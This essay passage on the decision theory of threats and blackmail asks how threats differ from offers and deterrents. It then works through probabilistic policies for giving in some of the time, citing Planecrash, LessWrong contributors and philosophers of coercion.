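The lender repossesses the house to recover its money, so a borrower who ignored the letter on principle would lose the house. In a slump, though, the legal costs might exceed what the house would sell for. The lender would then repossess only to keep its other borrowers paying, and its letter would become a threat by the tests of cost and purpose, even though the borrower's obligations had not changed.

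A sufficiently ruthless robber passes as honest, because if he would gain by shooting his victim and robbing the body, he is only describing his alternatives. Readers of *Planecrash* have discussed farmers who face bandits of this kind, and on one interpretation of Yudkowsky's account, the farmers should hand over the grain. But if they do, every bandit has a reason to seem willing to kill, and the farmers have to guess which ones are bluffing.

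Deterrence is the hardest case. Ellsberg used the same framework for blackmail and deterrence and called both coercion. Retaliating after an attack leaves the retaliator worse off and achieves nothing by itself, so a commitment to retaliate counts as a threat on both grounds, and an ideal enemy would ignore it. Yet Yudkowsky also wants agents to deter attacks. The Eisenhower administration threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviets took West Berlin. One reviewer of *Planecrash* asked how the administration could have proved to the Soviets that this was a deterrent commitment and not a threat to be ignored, and suspected that nobody has worked out the mathematics.

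A defender can appeal to the default. An enemy that obeys a deterrent keeps the peace it already had, while a blackmail victim who obeys ends up 10 worse off. But people disagree about defaults too. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought countries could station missiles with their allies, as the Americans had in Turkey. The paper also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like blackmail, unless the couple happened to walk into a picture he was taking of something else and he is charging for the trouble of suppressing it.

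Philosophers of coercion have had the same difficulty. According to *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events, and Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they were used to being, but he is making a worse offer rather than a threat. Frankfurt preferred to compare the proposal with how things would be without the proposer's own contribution.

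Refusal itself counts as a threat under some of these definitions. In the blackmail case, a target that refuses gives up 90 to make the threatener 15 worse off than payment would have, and it adopts this policy because it expects the threatener to respond. "I will refuse if you threaten me" therefore meets the tests of cost and purpose, and a threatener that also ignored threats would disregard it and make its demand anyway. The usual reply is that the refuser wants only to be left alone, with both sides at 0, while the blackmailer wants more than that. This is reasonable, but it relies again on the default that the test of purpose was meant to replace.

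A further comment on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests a more practical definition for a policy chooser, under which a demand is a threat if you would do better to be known for refusing demands of that kind. Cooperating with blackmailers encourages people to dig up dirt on you, while cooperating with traders encourages them to bring more goods you may want to buy. This definition distinguishes the lender from the ordinary robber without needing a default outcome. It can't be a separate argument for refusing threats, since it already defines them as demands you do better to be known for refusing. It also gives no fixed answer about whether a deterrent is a threat. An enemy benefits from being known to ignore retaliation only if the other state checks for this before committing itself, which again depends on who moved first.

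### Giving in some of the time

An agent that refuses every threat does badly when someone threatens it anyway. *Planecrash* contains a policy for the ultimatum game that loses less, and Mikhail Samin, another contributor to LessWrong, has extended it to threats. Suppose an even split of 10 is fair and the proposer offers you 4. Always accepting would invite low offers, and always refusing would lose you the 4. Samin would have you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who keeps 6 if you accept, then expects slightly less than 5, so a fair offer would have been better for them. For an offer of 1, the probability is slightly below 5/9.

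In the blackmail case, a threat is unprofitable if the probability of payment, q, is below one third. A target that pays just under a third of the time therefore deters a well-informed threatener as effectively as one that never pays. If a threat comes anyway, the target that sometimes pays loses about (1/3) × 10 + (2/3) × 100 = 70 on average, while the one that never pays loses 100. If payers always receive threats, the mixed policy is better than always paying as long as it draws threats less than one time in seven. For refusing outright, the threshold is one in ten.

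More generally, if the threatener gains G from payment and loses c by doing the harm, q must be below c/(G + c). The target can therefore give in more often when the threatener would lose more by doing the harm. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if you swerve and −100 in a crash, while a fair arrangement would give each of you 2. You can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave that driver with less than 2 on average. In the blackmail case, the target must refuse more often because the threatener loses little by doing the harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a similar example, in which Alice demands $1,000 and can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys Bob's $10,000. These are the blackmail payoffs multiplied by a hundred, so Bob's limit is also one third.

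The formula doesn't help against an adversary that enjoys the harm, because c is then negative and no value of q makes the threat unprofitable. If the adversary acquired this taste in order to extract money, the target should use the adversary's earlier c, which brings the limit back to one third. A target that doesn't know c can't calculate a limit. Samin advises such a target not to give in, which led a reader to ask whether a driver should refuse to swerve for a boulder. Samin answered that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody rolled, or turned into, because they expected the driver to swerve.

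The threatener must know the odds of the target's die roll without being able to predict the result. If it could predict each roll, it would make its demand only when the target was going to pay, and the target would lose 3.3 on average instead of nothing. The target should also roll only once. If the threatener can repeat its demand before doing the harm, two independent rolls give it a 5/9 chance of payment, and the threat becomes profitable again.

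### Who can mix

The mixed policy distinguishes the two kinds of refuser. A target that chooses act by act pays if its dislike of giving in, k, is below 90, and refuses if k is above 90. A lottery between the two acts is worth the average of their values, so it can never be better than both. The target is willing to randomize only when k is exactly 90, and then it is equally willing to pay every time or never, so its preferences give it no reason to choose a probability just under one third.

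An agent that chooses between policies can strictly prefer a mixture of paying and refusing to either one alone. Suppose 5 per cent of threateners make their demand whatever the target's policy, and the rest check the policy first. Always paying is worth −10, always refusing −5, and paying just under a third of the time about −3.5. The mixture does better because of how threateners respond to the probability of payment, so its advantage disappears if the target considers only each act's future effects. For the same reason, a target that rolls a die to decide, and gets "refuse", will be tempted to roll again. This is MacIntosh's reversion problem, and the mixed policy works only for an agent that can resist the temptation.

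A target that pays a third of the time isn't necessarily choosing by policy. Its pride might vary with its mood, leaving k below 90 on one day in three. A better test would be to raise the threatener's cost of doing the harm from 5 to 10. A policy chooser that knew about the change would start paying almost half the time, while a target with changeable pride would have no reason to pay more often. A designer could produce the same response by giving the target a dislike of paying that lapsed on certain rolls of a die, but only by first working out the best policy and then building its odds into the target's preferences.
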